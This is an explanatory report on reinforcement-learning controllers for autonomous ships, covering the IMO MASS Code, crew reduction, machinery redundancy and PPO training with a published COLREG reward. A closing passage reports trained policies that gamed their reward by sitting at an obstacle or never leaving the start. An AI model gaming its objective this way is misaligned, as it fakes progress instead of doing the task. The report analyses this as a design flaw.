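# Reinforcement-learning controllers for autonomous ships: reliability, fault tolerance and human oversight with reduced crews

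## Ships, crews and learned controllers

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate, to a varying degree, without human interaction. The term covers both a container ship whose software keeps the bridge watch for part of a voyage and a survey vessel that never carries anybody. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first worldwide safety code for such ships in May 2026, and governments have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July. Meanwhile, researchers have been training ship controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to steer by trial and error, mostly in simulation. These developments raise the question of what such a controller must be able to do when few or no people are aboard to notice a fault, repair the equipment or take over.

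In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, a July 2026 article on Norwegian research, Krogness lists three reasons for owners to want smaller crews: lower costs, smaller ships that use less energy, and a shortage of seafarers. A 2021 industry report estimated that shipping would lack about 89,000 officers by 2026.

### What a crew does

A large cargo ship typically sails with about twenty people. An officer is always on watch on the bridge, comparing the ship's position with the voyage plan, following other traffic by radar and by eye, and applying COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. These rules determine which of two ships gives way and which lights, shapes and sound signals each must use. A lookout must listen as well as watch, because a fog signal or a call on VHF radio may be the first sign of another ship. According to The Maritime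 Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate fog signals or VHF calls.

Below deck, engineers look after the main engine, the generators, the fuel and cooling systems and the steering gear. Many ships already leave the engine room unattended at night, when automated systems monitor the machinery and an alarm wakes the duty engineer if a temperature or pressure goes outside its limits. These ships still need an engineer on board to respond to the alarm.

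Much of the rest is manual work, such as changing filters and seals, greasing, painting, and tracing a leak that someone smelled before any sensor detected it. In port, people handle the mooring lines. At anchor, someone has to free the devil's claw (a hook that holds the chain) and work the windlass brake. According to The Maritime Executive, suppliers will probably need years to develop machinery that does this dependably in salt water and rolling seas.

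When a smoke detector goes off on a conventional ship, a person goes to look. To replace that person, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* requires one means of detecting the fire, an independent means of confirming it, and a way to find its seat so that the right extinguishing system can start. Under the Code, rescue equipment should also work without a crew, and people the ship picks up from the water should be able to talk to a remote operations centre (ROC), a site away from the ship where operators can run some or all of its functions. According to the Code's preamble, these provisions are needed because older treaties presuppose a minimum number of people on board.

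### From voyage plan to propeller

Ship control works in layers. Suppose a small electric container ship is crossing a fjord. The top layer is the voyage plan, which sets the waypoints, the speeds and the waters to avoid, and changes perhaps once in a crossing. If a ferry approaches from starboard, the container ship must give way under COLREG, so the collision-avoidance layer orders a turn of 30 degrees to starboard for the next few minutes. The course and speed controller converts that order, second by second, into a demand for turning force and forward thrust.

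The thrust-allocation layer then selects a combination of thruster power and angle that produces the required force within every unit's limits. *Autonomous ships*, a 2022 bulletin from the law firm HFW, describes the Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland as having two 900-kilowatt propulsion pods and two 700-kilowatt side thrusters. Many combinations on such a ship give the same overall push. There is hardly anything to allocate on a ship with one propeller and one rudder. Machinery management, the lowest layer, keeps enough electrical power, cooling and battery charge available for the thrusters to produce the selected thrust.

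IMO divides the upper part of this stack into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. The other functions depend on situational awareness, which is the picture of the ship's surroundings and condition. Machinery has its own chapter in the Code. The Code does not name thrust allocation, nor does it name reinforcement learning, since it is designed to be neutral about technology.

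A learned controller, whose policy is trained rather than designed by an engineer, can sit in any of these layers. It can also span several, for instance by turning the positions of nearby ships directly into a rudder angle. In the collision-avoidance layer it replaces an officer's judgement, while in the course-control layer it replaces a device that has been automatic for generations. IMO draws a similar distinction. It says that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS", but that autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions of the crew does. On that reading, replacing an ordinary autopilot with a learned course-keeper would probably not make a ship a MASS, but replacing the watch officer with a learned collision-avoidance controller would.

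The low-level control layers can also cause accidents. Even if the collision-avoidance system selects the right turn, the ship can still hit a ferry if the allocation layer assigns half the thrust to a pod that has stopped working.

### Learning to hold a course

Reinforcement learning needs a set of observations, a set of actions and a reward. For a small steering example, let the ship be 20 degrees to the left of the course it should hold. Once a second the program receives the heading error and the rate of turn, and outputs one of three rudder positions: port, midships or starboard. The reward at each reading is minus the heading error in degrees, whichever side it falls on, so the sooner the ship settles on its course, the closer the total comes to zero. (It cannot reach zero, because the first reading already costs 20.)

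At first the program picks rudder positions more or less at random, in a simulator. In one run it holds starboard rudder until the error has almost gone. The ship's momentum carries the bow past the course before it comes back. Readings of the error, taken every ten seconds, are 20, 12, 3, 8, 10, 4 and 0 degrees, for a total reward of minus 57. In another run the program takes the rudder off early and applies a little port rudder. The readings are 20, 12, 5, 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a total of minus 38. Training adjusts the program so that the actions of the second run become more likely. After many thousands of runs, the program checks the swing before the ship reaches its course, as a helmsman does, although nobody programmed it to do so. The finished rule for choosing actions from observations is called the policy, and in practice it is usually a neural network.

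The example also shows that the method depends on the reward and the simulator. The reward did not penalize rudder movement, so a policy that constantly swung the rudder from side to side could still score well. If the rudder never jammed in the simulator, the policy was never rewarded for responding well to a jam.

A conventional autopilot reaches the same counter-rudder by formula. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds up three terms, where e is the heading error:

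rudder angle = Kp × e + Ki × (accumulated e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The first term steers harder the further the ship is off course. The second builds up slowly and cancels a steady push, such as wind on one side of the hull. The third opposes a fast swing. With Kp at 0.5, Kd at 8 seconds and the middle term left out, a ship that is 20 degrees off course and not yet turning gets 10 degrees of starboard rudder. When it is 10 degrees off and turning back at one degree per second, the sum is 5 minus 8, which gives 3 degrees of port rudder. An engineer can work out by hand what the three gains will do and retune them. However, gains tuned for a loaded ship at full speed may work badly when the same ship is empty and slow, and the formula does not account for other traffic.

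Model predictive control can account for traffic. At each step, the controller uses a mathematical model of the ship to predict where different sequences of rudder and thrust would take the ship over the next minute or several minutes. It discards sequences that break a constraint, such as the rudder's limits or a minimum distance from a ferry, and picks the best of the rest according to its objective function. It applies only the first action in that sequence, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements.

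Model predictive control optimises repeatedly at sea, using an explicit model and constraints that an engineer can inspect. Reinforcement learning does its searching in advance, so the trained policy needs only one quick pass through a network at each step. This is attractive when the ship's behaviour is hard to model or when many vessels interact. But the ferry's safety distance may have entered the training only as a penalty in the reward, which at best makes violations rare, because the policy itself has no built-in rule to prevent them.

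IMO uses two terms for the limits of these controllers. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to a single system and is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". It covers wind, waves and geography, as well as internal events such as component failure. The operational envelope (OE) describes the whole ship's capabilities and limitations in all operating conditions, including foreseeable degraded states. One of the Code's sample limits is a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles.

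If fog pushes a camera-based collision-avoidance system out of its ODD, the ship may still be inside its OE, provided that an operator with radar can take over the watch. The Code treats this as a degraded state in which the ship may continue operating. The ship should enter a predefined fallback state only when it as a whole leaves its OE. A system should also be able to detect whether it is still within its own ODD. A PID autopilot can do this by comparing a few measurements with a few thresholds. A learned controller's ODD can be justified only for the conditions its training and testing covered, which are much harder to express as thresholds.

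### Fewer people, remote people, no people, nobody watching

People often confuse four conditions when they discuss autonomous ships. A ship has a reduced crew when some jobs have moved ashore or to software but people remain aboard. In remote operation, a person outside the ship commands a function, whether or not anyone is aboard. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard, regardless of who makes the decisions. A function is unsupervised when nobody, aboard or elsewhere, is watching it at the time.

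The number of people aboard a ship, its degree of automation and the amount of human supervision can vary independently. On a fully crewed ship, an engine room left empty at night runs unsupervised for hours. The gas carrier Prism Courage crossed from the Gulf of Mexico to South Korea in 2022 with its crew aboard throughout, and HFW reports that its autonomous navigation system handled half of the roughly 20,000 kilometres. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel for mapping and inspecting the seabed, has nobody aboard, but operators ashore control it. According to Krogness, it needs 75 per cent fewer crew than the large offshore ships it replaces, which means it still needs a quarter as many people.

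The level of supervision can also vary. In SEAMLESS, a research project that demonstrated fleet control in the Oslofjord in late May 2026, a shore crew monitors several ships at once and in normal operation sees only the most critical information. When one ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and switches their screens to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. Someone is always on duty, but for most of a voyage nobody is watching any one ship closely, so a fault that raises no alert may go unnoticed.

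IMO's older vocabulary does not separate these conditions well. IMO distinguished four degrees of autonomy for a scoping exercise, finished in 2021, to find out which treaty rules stood in the way of autonomous ships. A ship at degree one has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers aboard operate it. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers aboard. Degree three is the same but with no seafarers aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

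The adopted MASS Code does not contain these degrees, although press reports sometimes attribute them to it. Its closest wording is "to a varying degree", in the definition of a MASS. The Code instead uses functions and "modes of operation". The mode is whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. The record that accompanies a ship's certificate has a table for each phase of the voyage. For every function and mode, it shows who or what performs the function, who or what supervises it, and from where each does so.

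This is clumsier than a number from one to four, but it fits real ships better. Krogness describes three Norwegian ships that share one chief engineer in a ROC but still have navigators on board, so their machinery looks like degree two and their navigation like degree one. This approach also fits the organisation around the ship better. *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, by the Norwegian ship classification company DNV, presents the vessel, the ROC, the digital link and the people as one operating system on which safety depends.

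The Code has no mode in which a whole ship is unsupervised. Its definition of an "agent" allows software to supervise a function, but the ship should always have a human master with the means to intervene.

### Crew reduction in late 2026

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that a limited number of ships are crewless or remotely operated, and that a growing number are in successful trials. Examples of individual ships are consistent with this, though the evidence on them varies in age.

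Marit, an all-electric cargo vessel of the Norwegian company ASKO, was designed to cross the Oslofjord with no crew. Krogness reports that in July 2026 the ship was awaiting final approval and had two people aboard who could take control. On the three ships that share a chief engineer, which Krogness does not name, the navigator is to move ashore next and the captain last, with each step subject to approval. Håvard Nordahl of the research institute SINTEF Ocean told Krogness that both the technology and the regulations were still immature.

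Reach Remote has gone further, with smaller vessels that do different work. *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) reported in May that the company's first two uncrewed vessels were sailing in the North Sea and in Australian waters. Bjørg Mathisen Døving, a vice-president of the firm, said it had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel.

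Yara Birkeland began regular voyages in April 2022 with a crew aboard and a two-year trial ahead. According to HFW, the plan was for a robotic mooring arm to replace two people first, after which the chief engineer would move ashore, followed by the two navigators. This plan does not establish how the ship is manned in 2026. Four years later, the three ships in Krogness's article are following the same order and have reached the stage of moving the engineer ashore.

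The Chinese container ship Zhi Fei, which has manned, remote-control and unmanned modes, entered regular service between Qingdao and Dongjiakou in the same month of 2022. The Maritime Executive credits it with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. Neither that article nor HFW's bulletin gives a crew count, and a ship can sail autonomously with a full crew aboard. In Japan, the MEGURI2040 programme ran what HFW calls the first sea trial of an unmanned container ship, from Tsuruga to Sakai on 24 and 25 January 2022. The trial shows that the voyage was possible in the conditions of those two days, but not how such a ship would perform over a year of routine service.

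HFW mentions artificial intelligence for reacting to obstacles on Yara Birkeland, but neither HFW nor Krogness reports a controller trained by reinforcement learning on any of these ships. The ships' record is evidence about moving people ashore, but it cannot show how learned controllers perform in service.

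## What is lost when the crew gets smaller

It is more useful to define a reduced crew by the functions it can no longer perform than by its headcount. Leaving the cook ashore removes one person, as does leaving the chief engineer. The others can take over the cooking, but without the chief engineer there may be nobody aboard who can restart a generator after it shuts down.

In *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Roa divides a crew's machinery work into six functions. Crew members clean filters and do other routine maintenance. They walk round the machinery, looking and listening. They set the valves and start the pumps that an engine needs before it can run. About once a day they swap running machines for standby ones so that they wear evenly. When a machine shuts itself down, they work out why, reset the safety device and restart the machine. They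 also deal with fire and flooding by closing doors and dampers, cutting off fuel and pumping out water. On a ship without people, software has to take over all of this, although designers can avoid some routine maintenance by choosing equipment that needs none during a mission.

Engine rooms left unattended at night fall far short of this. According to Roa, the rules for them assume at most 24 hours without attention. Their automation can start a standby pump, slow an engine in trouble, move fuel between tanks and match the generators to the load, but the duty engineer still does the diagnosis and the restart.

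### Noticing, mending and making do

Designers build some redundancy into a ship, such as a second cooling pump, and the crew adds more that nobody planned. An engineer walking past hears a bearing start to grind, smells hot insulation or finds a wet patch on the floor plates, and tightens, replaces or bypasses something before any alarm goes off.

Eriksen (2021), in *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, analysed a cooling system that shows why a spare machine cannot do the crew's job. Two pumps serve the main engine, and the standby pump starts automatically if the outlet pressure falls below a set value. A large leak from the running pump triggers that changeover, but a small one may not lower the pressure enough. In that case the water drains away until the engine shuts down, even though the standby pump still works.

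Eriksen's doctoral thesis consists of seven papers and draws on near-miss reports, maintenance records from five ships, failure data from the offshore industry, interviews, and field work on four ships. For one paper, Eriksen reviewed 7,205 near-miss reports and selected the 481 events that could have ended in a serious fire, flood, collision or grounding. People on board had discovered 87 per cent of these events, and alarms or gauges 11 per cent. Among the fire risks, people had discovered 94 per cent.

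These percentages overstate what a ship would lose. Existing alarms would have caught many of the events eventually, though with less time left to act. The reports came from crews, who can only report what they noticed. Crews also create some hazards. Their errors caused 38 per cent of the 481 events, and 65 of the fire risks involved tumble dryers, ovens and similar equipment that an uncrewed ship would not carry.

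Eriksen then judged, for each type of event, whether a similar ship without people could have stopped it from getting worse. The chances of this were lower for a little under half of the fire and flooding events. In nearly all the others, the ship could contain the problem, for example by shutting off a leaking pipe, but could not repair it, and would sail on with one system fewer. Collisions and groundings hardly changed, but only because Eriksen assumed that people would be aboard or in remote control near land, where 92 per cent of those events occurred. These are one engineer's judgements about a ship with today's equipment. A ship designed to sail without people would have more sensors and more remote-controlled valves.

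### Spare machines and shared failures

If nobody can repair a machine at sea, the ship can carry a second one. Eriksen calculated how much this helps with pumps, using an offshore record of 524 critical failures in 8.67 million operating hours. On a ship that spends half the year at sea, a single pump has a 23 per cent chance of failing within the year. With a second pump on standby, the yearly chance that both fail independently on the same voyage is 0.02 per cent for one-day voyages and 0.26 per cent for fourteen-day voyages.

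Voyage length matters because, without engineers aboard, a failed pump stays out of service until the ship reaches port. Engineers would usually repair it long before the other pump failed. Adding a third pump lowers the fourteen-day figure to 0.0018 per cent.

All these figures assume that the pumps fail for unrelated reasons. In a common-cause failure, a single event disables machines that were supposed to back each other up. The cruise ship Viking Sky blacked out and nearly ran aground after bad weather and poor operating practice together caused three seemingly separate diesel generators to lose lubricating-oil pressure. When Eriksen assumed that 1 per cent of pump failures disable every pump at once, the yearly chance of losing them all could not fall below 0.26 per cent, however many pumps the ship carried. The true share is unknown. Eriksen cites a 2012 estimate of up to 10 per cent,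 but notes that its basis is unclear.

The same calculation works for engines. Suppose an engine fails on average once in 2,000 running hours and the voyage lasts 240 hours. The probability of a failure on the voyage is then about 240/2,000, or 0.12. (The exact value, 1 − e^(−0.12), is 0.113.) If the ship has two engines that fail independently and can get home on either, it loses both with probability 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144, or about once in 70 voyages.

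If 10 per cent of each engine's failures are shared, perhaps because both engines burn fuel from the same contaminated tank, the shared event has a probability of 0.012. Each engine still has a 0.108 probability of failing independently, so the probability that both do is 0.108 squared, or 0.0117. The total probability of losing both engines is about 0.024, or once in 42 voyages. Adding a third engine on the same fuel would only reduce the probability of losing every engine to about 0.013, because the shared event would stop all three.

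The final case adds a crew that can repair 80 per cent of failures, shared or not, before they do harm. The 80 per cent is assumed, not measured. A fifth of the failures then last, which leaves a probability of 0.0024 for the shared event and 0.0216 for each engine's own failures. The chance that both engines have lasting failures of their own is 0.0216 squared, or about 0.0005. Adding the shared event brings the total to about 0.003, or once in 350 voyages.

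| Arrangement | Probability of lasting loss of propulsion on one voyage |
|---|---|
| One engine, no repair | 0.12 |
| Two engines, all failures independent, no repair | 0.014 |
| Two engines, 10% of failures shared, no repair | 0.024 |
| Three engines, 10% of failures shared, no repair | 0.013 |
| One engine, crew repairs 80% | 0.024 |
| Two engines, 10% of failures shared, crew repairs 80% | 0.003 |

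With these numbers, one engine and a repair crew are as good as two engines and no crew. But the comparison overstates the value of the crew in one respect, because a ship with a single engine drifts during repairs, which may be harmless in mid-ocean but fatal in a harbour channel.

### An engine room left alone for 500 hours

MUNIN, a European research project on an unmanned bulk carrier, set a target of 500 hours (about 21 days) without human intervention. Abaei, Hekkenberg and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic model to evaluate the resilience of unattended machinery plants*, assessed whether the engine room of a short-sea merchant ship could meet that target. They started from survey estimates of how often each component needs maintenance or repair, used a Bayesian model to turn these into daily probabilities of critical failure, and simulated 1,000 days of operation. Seven components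 could stop the ship immediately: the gearbox, the cylinder cover, the seal where the propeller shaft leaves the hull, three kinds of cooling-water pump and the turbocharger.

In the unmodified engine room, these components began to degrade after 15 days, short of the target. Abaei and colleagues then gave the seal and each kind of pump one spare. With these spares, degradation began on day 82, and the daily probability of a critical component failure fell by half, from 0.000345 to 0.000172. The gearbox, cylinder cover and turbocharger had no spare, so a failure in any of them would still stop the ship.

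The estimate of 67 extra days is probably optimistic, because the formula for the spares assumes that the changeover always works and has no term for an event that disables a unit and its spare together. The benefit also comes late. By day 20, just before the 500-hour mark, the spares had improved the reliability of the engine room by less than 0.75 per cent. Abaei and colleagues caution that the result holds for this case and not for autonomous ships in general.

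An earlier master's thesis from Delft, *Improving The Reliability Of Ship Machinery* (Brocken, 2016), also recommended spares. It compared remedies for known failures and found that redundancy helped most, while better maintenance achieved little. With all the best remedies in place, the machinery would run for nine years on average between failures. Leaving out cabins and other equipment for people would save enough money to pay for the three most effective remedies.

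However, Brocken points out that the records behind that estimate do not show which failures the crew had prevented, and Eriksen sees the same gap in the offshore database. The failure rates come from machines that had people around them, so a machine with nobody to stop small leaks will probably fail more often than those rates. Nobody yet has the data to say how much more often.

### Why owners have not cut further

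The law leaves most owners room to cut their crews further. Of 210 ships Eriksen examined, 97 per cent carried more people than their legal minimum. Crewing managers at two Danish shipping companies said in interviews that the workload required the extra people. Eriksen concludes that workload is the only factor limiting further cuts.

Most of a crew's work has little to do with steering. Eriksen interviewed crews on four ships about their working time and found that navigation took up 12 to 17 per cent, so even a controller that navigated perfectly would take over at most about a sixth of the work on a large ship. On the three larger ships, about half of the work other than catering and hotel service was maintenance, which is hard to automate because the jobs are varied and physical. Eriksen estimated that automation could realistically remove 16 to 24 per cent of the total workload. The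 fourth ship, a small ferry, spent only 7 per cent of its working time on maintenance, and 62 per cent of its work had medium or high potential for automation, compared with 19 to 25 per cent on the others.

Removing the whole crew would not remove the need for maintenance either. Records from five gas tankers showed an average of 14,311 hours of maintenance per ship per year, enough for more than eight full-time jobs. Having no cabins or lifeboats to maintain would cut the total by 18 per cent, but Eriksen assumed that an unmanned ship would need a second main engine and a second steering gear, whose maintenance would add back 14 per cent. The tankers spent only 14 per cent of their time in port, so doing all the work there would require nearly eleven people working round the clock at every call.

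These findings date from 2021, before the three Norwegian ships that share a chief engineer ashore had reached their present stage. But an engineer in a remote operations centre can diagnose a fault and still have nobody to send to repair it. On those ships, the people aboard have to do the manual work, or it has to wait until the ship reaches port.

### Cases in which repair decided the outcome, or came too late

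The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, an uncrewed 15-metre trimaran, left Plymouth in England for the United States in June 2021 and turned back after three days. ProMare, the research organisation that ran the project with IBM, found that a metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust had fractured. On the second attempt, in 2022, the ship diverted first to the Azores and then to Halifax in Canada because of electrical faults. None of these faults was in the navigation software. An engineer aboard might well have patched the coupling and carried on, but without one the ship had to head for somewhere with people who could repair it.

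The container ship Dali had a full crew when it lost power off Baltimore in March 2024. In its final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the first blackout to a loose signal wire in the electrical system. The crew closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power in about a minute. Then the ship blacked out again because the running generators shared a fuel pump that did not restart by itself after a power loss. People had chosen to run the generators that way. About four minutes after the first blackout, the ship hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, and six road workers died. An empty ship would have had no one to make the crew's repair, but even that repair was not enough because there was so little time.

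The Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad, which sailed under a lean crewing concept with fewer people and heavy reliance on automation, sank after colliding with an oil tanker in November 2018. According to Penn's *From Cruise Ships to Combat*, the Norwegian investigation found that high crew turnover had left people undertrained and too reliant on automation. Inexperience was more of a problem than having too few people to make repairs. A smaller crew has fewer people to teach newcomers, and each departure takes away a larger share of what the crew knows. Penn, a Rolls-Royce engineer who favours lean crews, argues that other Norwegian ships have run the concept successfully by following its procedures strictly. He also notes that after operations in the Red Sea, the French navy announced it would increase crew sizes by almost 20 per cent, which he attributes to fatigue.

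### Thirty days without maintenance

Navies have set a harder target than MUNIN's. Roa, who manages machinery control engineering for the US Navy's unmanned vessels, writes of 30 days or more without human intervention. In the defence act for 2021, the US Congress required the Navy to show, before buying large unmanned ships, that their engines could run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair.

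One successful 720-hour test is weak evidence that an engine is reliable enough. An engine that fails on average every 2,000 hours would pass such a test about seven times in ten, but an engine working alone would have to average about 14,000 hours between failures to have a 95 per cent chance of lasting 720 hours.

Designers have tried to reach such endurance both by adding equipment and by removing it. The US Navy's Overlord vessels, which can sail with or without a crew, have five engines driving water jets and three generator sets, and their builders fitted some engines with three oil filters instead of one. Penn observes that the extra equipment lengthens the time at sea but gives the shipyard more to overhaul afterwards. Cruise operators have often replaced six engines with four larger ones. They can still take one engine out for overhaul and cope with a breakdown in another, and they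 have fewer parts to maintain.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, designed its 55-metre ship Defiant never to have anyone aboard at sea, so it has no accommodation. This eliminates the equipment that people need, but it also rules out putting a repair team aboard for a long passage if the machinery proves less reliable than its designers hoped.

### What this demands of a controller

A controller on a ship with few or no people has to do some of the crew's work and keep working when the rest is not done. For a learned controller, training has to include most of the following.

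- It needs measurements that replace what people saw, heard and smelled, such as vibration, tank levels and slow pressure trends. It should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a machine is healthy.
- It has to keep track of which machines still work and how far away the next repair is. In training, a failed pump should stay failed until port.
- Its simulator must include events that disable several machines at once. If every fault occurs independently, the policy will learn to trust spares more than it should.
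- It, or the machinery system beneath it, must know which machines restart by themselves, in what order to start the others, and when a reset would make the damage worse.
- It should spare the equipment, because constant rudder movement wears out a steering gear that nobody will service for weeks.
- After each fault it has to work out whether the ship can safely continue, and steer within what the remaining equipment can do. Roa suggests adapting the software that already makes the first of these checks on ships that hold position with thrusters.
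- It must tell the people who remain, aboard or ashore, what has failed and what it has already tried, early enough for them to do something about it.

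## How reinforcement learning controls a ship

Training takes place in a simulator because trial and error on a real ship would cause collisions. The simulator calculates how the ship responds to each command, and the training algorithm uses the outcome to adjust the policy.

### The simulated ship

Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their simulator around CyberShip II, a 1.255-metre model of a supply ship. The simulated ship does not roll or pitch, so its north position, east position and heading are enough to locate it. Its motion also takes three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. If the vector ν holds these three, the equation of motion is

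M × dν/dt + C(ν)ν + D(ν)ν = B × f

M is the mass of the ship plus the water it pushes along as it accelerates. C covers the forces that arise when a moving ship turns, and D is the resistance of the water. The vector f holds the commands, and B converts them into forces on the hull. At each step, the simulator solves for dν/dt, updates the speeds and moves the ship a little.

A simpler equation, the Nomoto model, covers turning alone:

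T × (change in rate of turn per second) + rate of turn = K × rudder angle

T measures how sluggish the ship is. Suppose T is 20 seconds and the ship is turning at one degree per second when the rudder returns to midships. The ship swings through another 20 degrees before it steadies. If the simulator had set T to 5 seconds, the policy would have learned to counter a swing of only 5 degrees, so the real ship would overshoot.

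Meyer and colleagues left out wind, waves and currents. They argue that a policy able to handle a model ship could probably handle a full-sized one, because the same equations describe both, with different parameter values. But a trained network fits only one set of values, so a bigger ship needs new training and good measurements of its own behaviour.

### Observations and actions

The simulated ship has 180 range sensors that reach 1.5 kilometres. When Meyer and colleagues gave the network all 180 readings, training stalled, and using fewer sensors did not help. They then grouped the sensors into nine sectors, narrow at the bow and wide at the stern. For each sector, the network receives the distance the ship can travel before the gaps become too narrow for its hull, and two numbers for the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle.

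Six more numbers describe the ship's own situation: its three speeds, its cross-track error (the distance to the nearest point of the planned path), and two heading errors measured against a point 3 kilometres further along the path. In total, the policy works from 33 numbers. The simulator supplies the other ships' velocities exactly, but a real ship has to estimate them from radar, cameras or radio reports.

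The policy outputs a forward thrust and a turning moment. In other designs, the policy chooses a heading and an ordinary PID autopilot controls the rudder. This makes the learning problem easier, but the ship depends on both controllers working.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains two networks. The policy network turns the observations into an average thrust and an average turning moment, and the program draws the actual commands at random from around those averages. The program needs this randomness to try new actions. The value network estimates the total future reward from the present situation, with later rewards counting for less. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Meyer and colleagues chose, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value.

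Training then repeats a cycle:

1. Eight copies of the simulated ship each sail for 1,024 steps under the current policy, which produces 8,192 records of what the policy observed, what it did and what reward followed.
2. For each action, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the value network had predicted. Suppose the network valued a situation at 50, and a turn to starboard earned 1 and led to a situation valued at 53. The advantage is 1 + 0.999 × 53 − 50, or about 3.9. (In practice the algorithm blends this one-step estimate with longer ones.)
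3. The algorithm adjusts the policy network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
4. It corrects the value network using the rewards that actually followed, discards the records and collects new ones with the changed policy.

In the third step, PPO limits how far the policy can move at once. Let the ratio be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

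min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × advantage)

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearest limit. For the starboard turn, the expression rises from 3.9 at a ratio of 1 to 4.7 at a ratio of 1.2, and then stays flat. The algorithm gains nothing by making the turn more likely still until it has fresh records. This matters because the advantages describe the old policy and become less reliable as the new one moves away from it.

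*Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms’ Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters* (Larsen, Teigen and colleagues, 2021) describes three alternatives to PPO that store and reuse old records. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) outputs one definite action. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for acting randomly, so that it keeps exploring. These methods usually need less simulated sailing than PPO but are less stable.

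An older method, the deep Q-network, estimates the value of every action on a fixed list and picks the one with the highest value. *Deep reinforcement learning model for Multi-Ship collision avoidance decision making*, from July 2025, lists one such controller for restricted waterways. That controller could change heading but not speed, and it handled at most three vessels. In 2020, Meyer and colleagues cited work on learned path-following from 2018 and multi-ship collision avoidance from 2019.

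### A published reward, term by term

In the reward that Meyer and colleagues published, a collision scores −10,000. At every other step the reward is

λ × path term + static-obstacle term + other-ships term + living penalty

The path term combines heading, speed and cross-track error:

path term = (u/Umax × cos(heading error) + g) × (exp(−k × cross-track error) + g) − g²

In this formula, u is the forward speed and Umax the maximum speed. The second bracket is largest when the ship is on its path. Alone, it would reward a ship for reaching the path and stopping there, so the first bracket rewards movement in the right direction. The constant g preserves some reward when one bracket is near zero, for example when the ship is far off the path but heading back. With g at 1, a ship moving along its path at full speed receives a reward of 3 per step, and a ship lying still on the path receives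 1.

The static-obstacle term is a weighted average over the 180 sensors. Each sensor contributes −75 × exp(−0.01 × distance), so the penalty rises steeply as land gets close. A reading straight ahead counts about 17 times as much as one directly to the side.

For other ships, the basic penalty is

−75 × exp((a × closing speed − b) × distance)

and the COLREG rules enter through a and b. In most encounters the rules lead a ship to pass with the other vessel on its port side, so a vessel to starboard should cost more. The designers therefore set b at 0.007 to starboard, 0.009 to port and 0.010 astern, and a smaller b makes the penalty fade more slowly with distance. The value of a also depends on the side, and on whether the other ship is approaching or moving away.

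The factor λ reduces the path term when another ship is near, so that the policy does not end an avoidance turn early to return to its path. λ drops to about 0.02 close to an approaching ship and to about 0.12 close to a departing one. The living penalty is a small constant loss at every step, which discourages slow progress.

This reward has about twenty numbers that the designers chose by intuition and adjusted after watching the results. None of its terms checks whether the policy has obeyed a rule. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) defines the duty to give way more strictly, with a logical formula that requires a give-way vessel to manoeuvre within a set time and to be off the collision course within twice that time. It trains policies on encounters selected because they cause violations.

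The COLREG study also assumed that its small ship always had to give way, so the policy never learned when the rules require a ship to hold its course and speed. The study based this assumption on Rule 18, which protects vessels that are restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, but a ship does not fall into that category merely because it is large.

In simple tests the policy reliably turned to starboard when another ship approached from within 5 degrees of dead ahead. When a crossing ship came from more than 45 degrees off the bow, the policy passed ahead of it with a good margin, although Rule 15 requires the give-way vessel to avoid this if it can. The researchers also tested the policy in a simulated Trondheim Fjord, with real terrain and recorded traffic. It steered successfully between small islands. In training it had always had room to go around other ships, and when it met one in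 a narrow strait, it strayed off course in search of another route.

The balance between reward terms can matter as much as their form. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (Meyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study with only stationary obstacles, reported success rates from 84 to 100 per cent, depending on how strongly the policy favoured path following over collision avoidance.

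### Scoring well by standing still

Larsen and colleagues compared PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on courses that ranged from an empty straight line to a curved path with 11 fixed obstacles and 17 moving ships. Each algorithm trained for 1.5 million one-second steps, about 17 days of simulated sailing. PPO completed every course. On courses with fixed obstacles, the other three covered less than half of the path on average, though they almost never hit anything. On the first of these courses, the DDPG and SAC policies followed the path to an obstacle and stayed there until the 10,000-second time limit, while the TD3 policy never left the start.

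The reward, from the same family as the one above, largely explains this. With its published settings, a ship lying still on its path with nothing near it earns 0.5 from the path term and loses 0.55 to the living penalty. The formula doubles negative totals, so the ship loses 0.1 points per second, or 1,000 points over the whole 10,000 seconds. The penalty for a collision is 10,000 points. A ship that sails the 8-kilometre course perfectly at full speed takes about 800 seconds and earns at most about 800 points.

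| What the policy does | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Sails the course without a collision | at most +800 |
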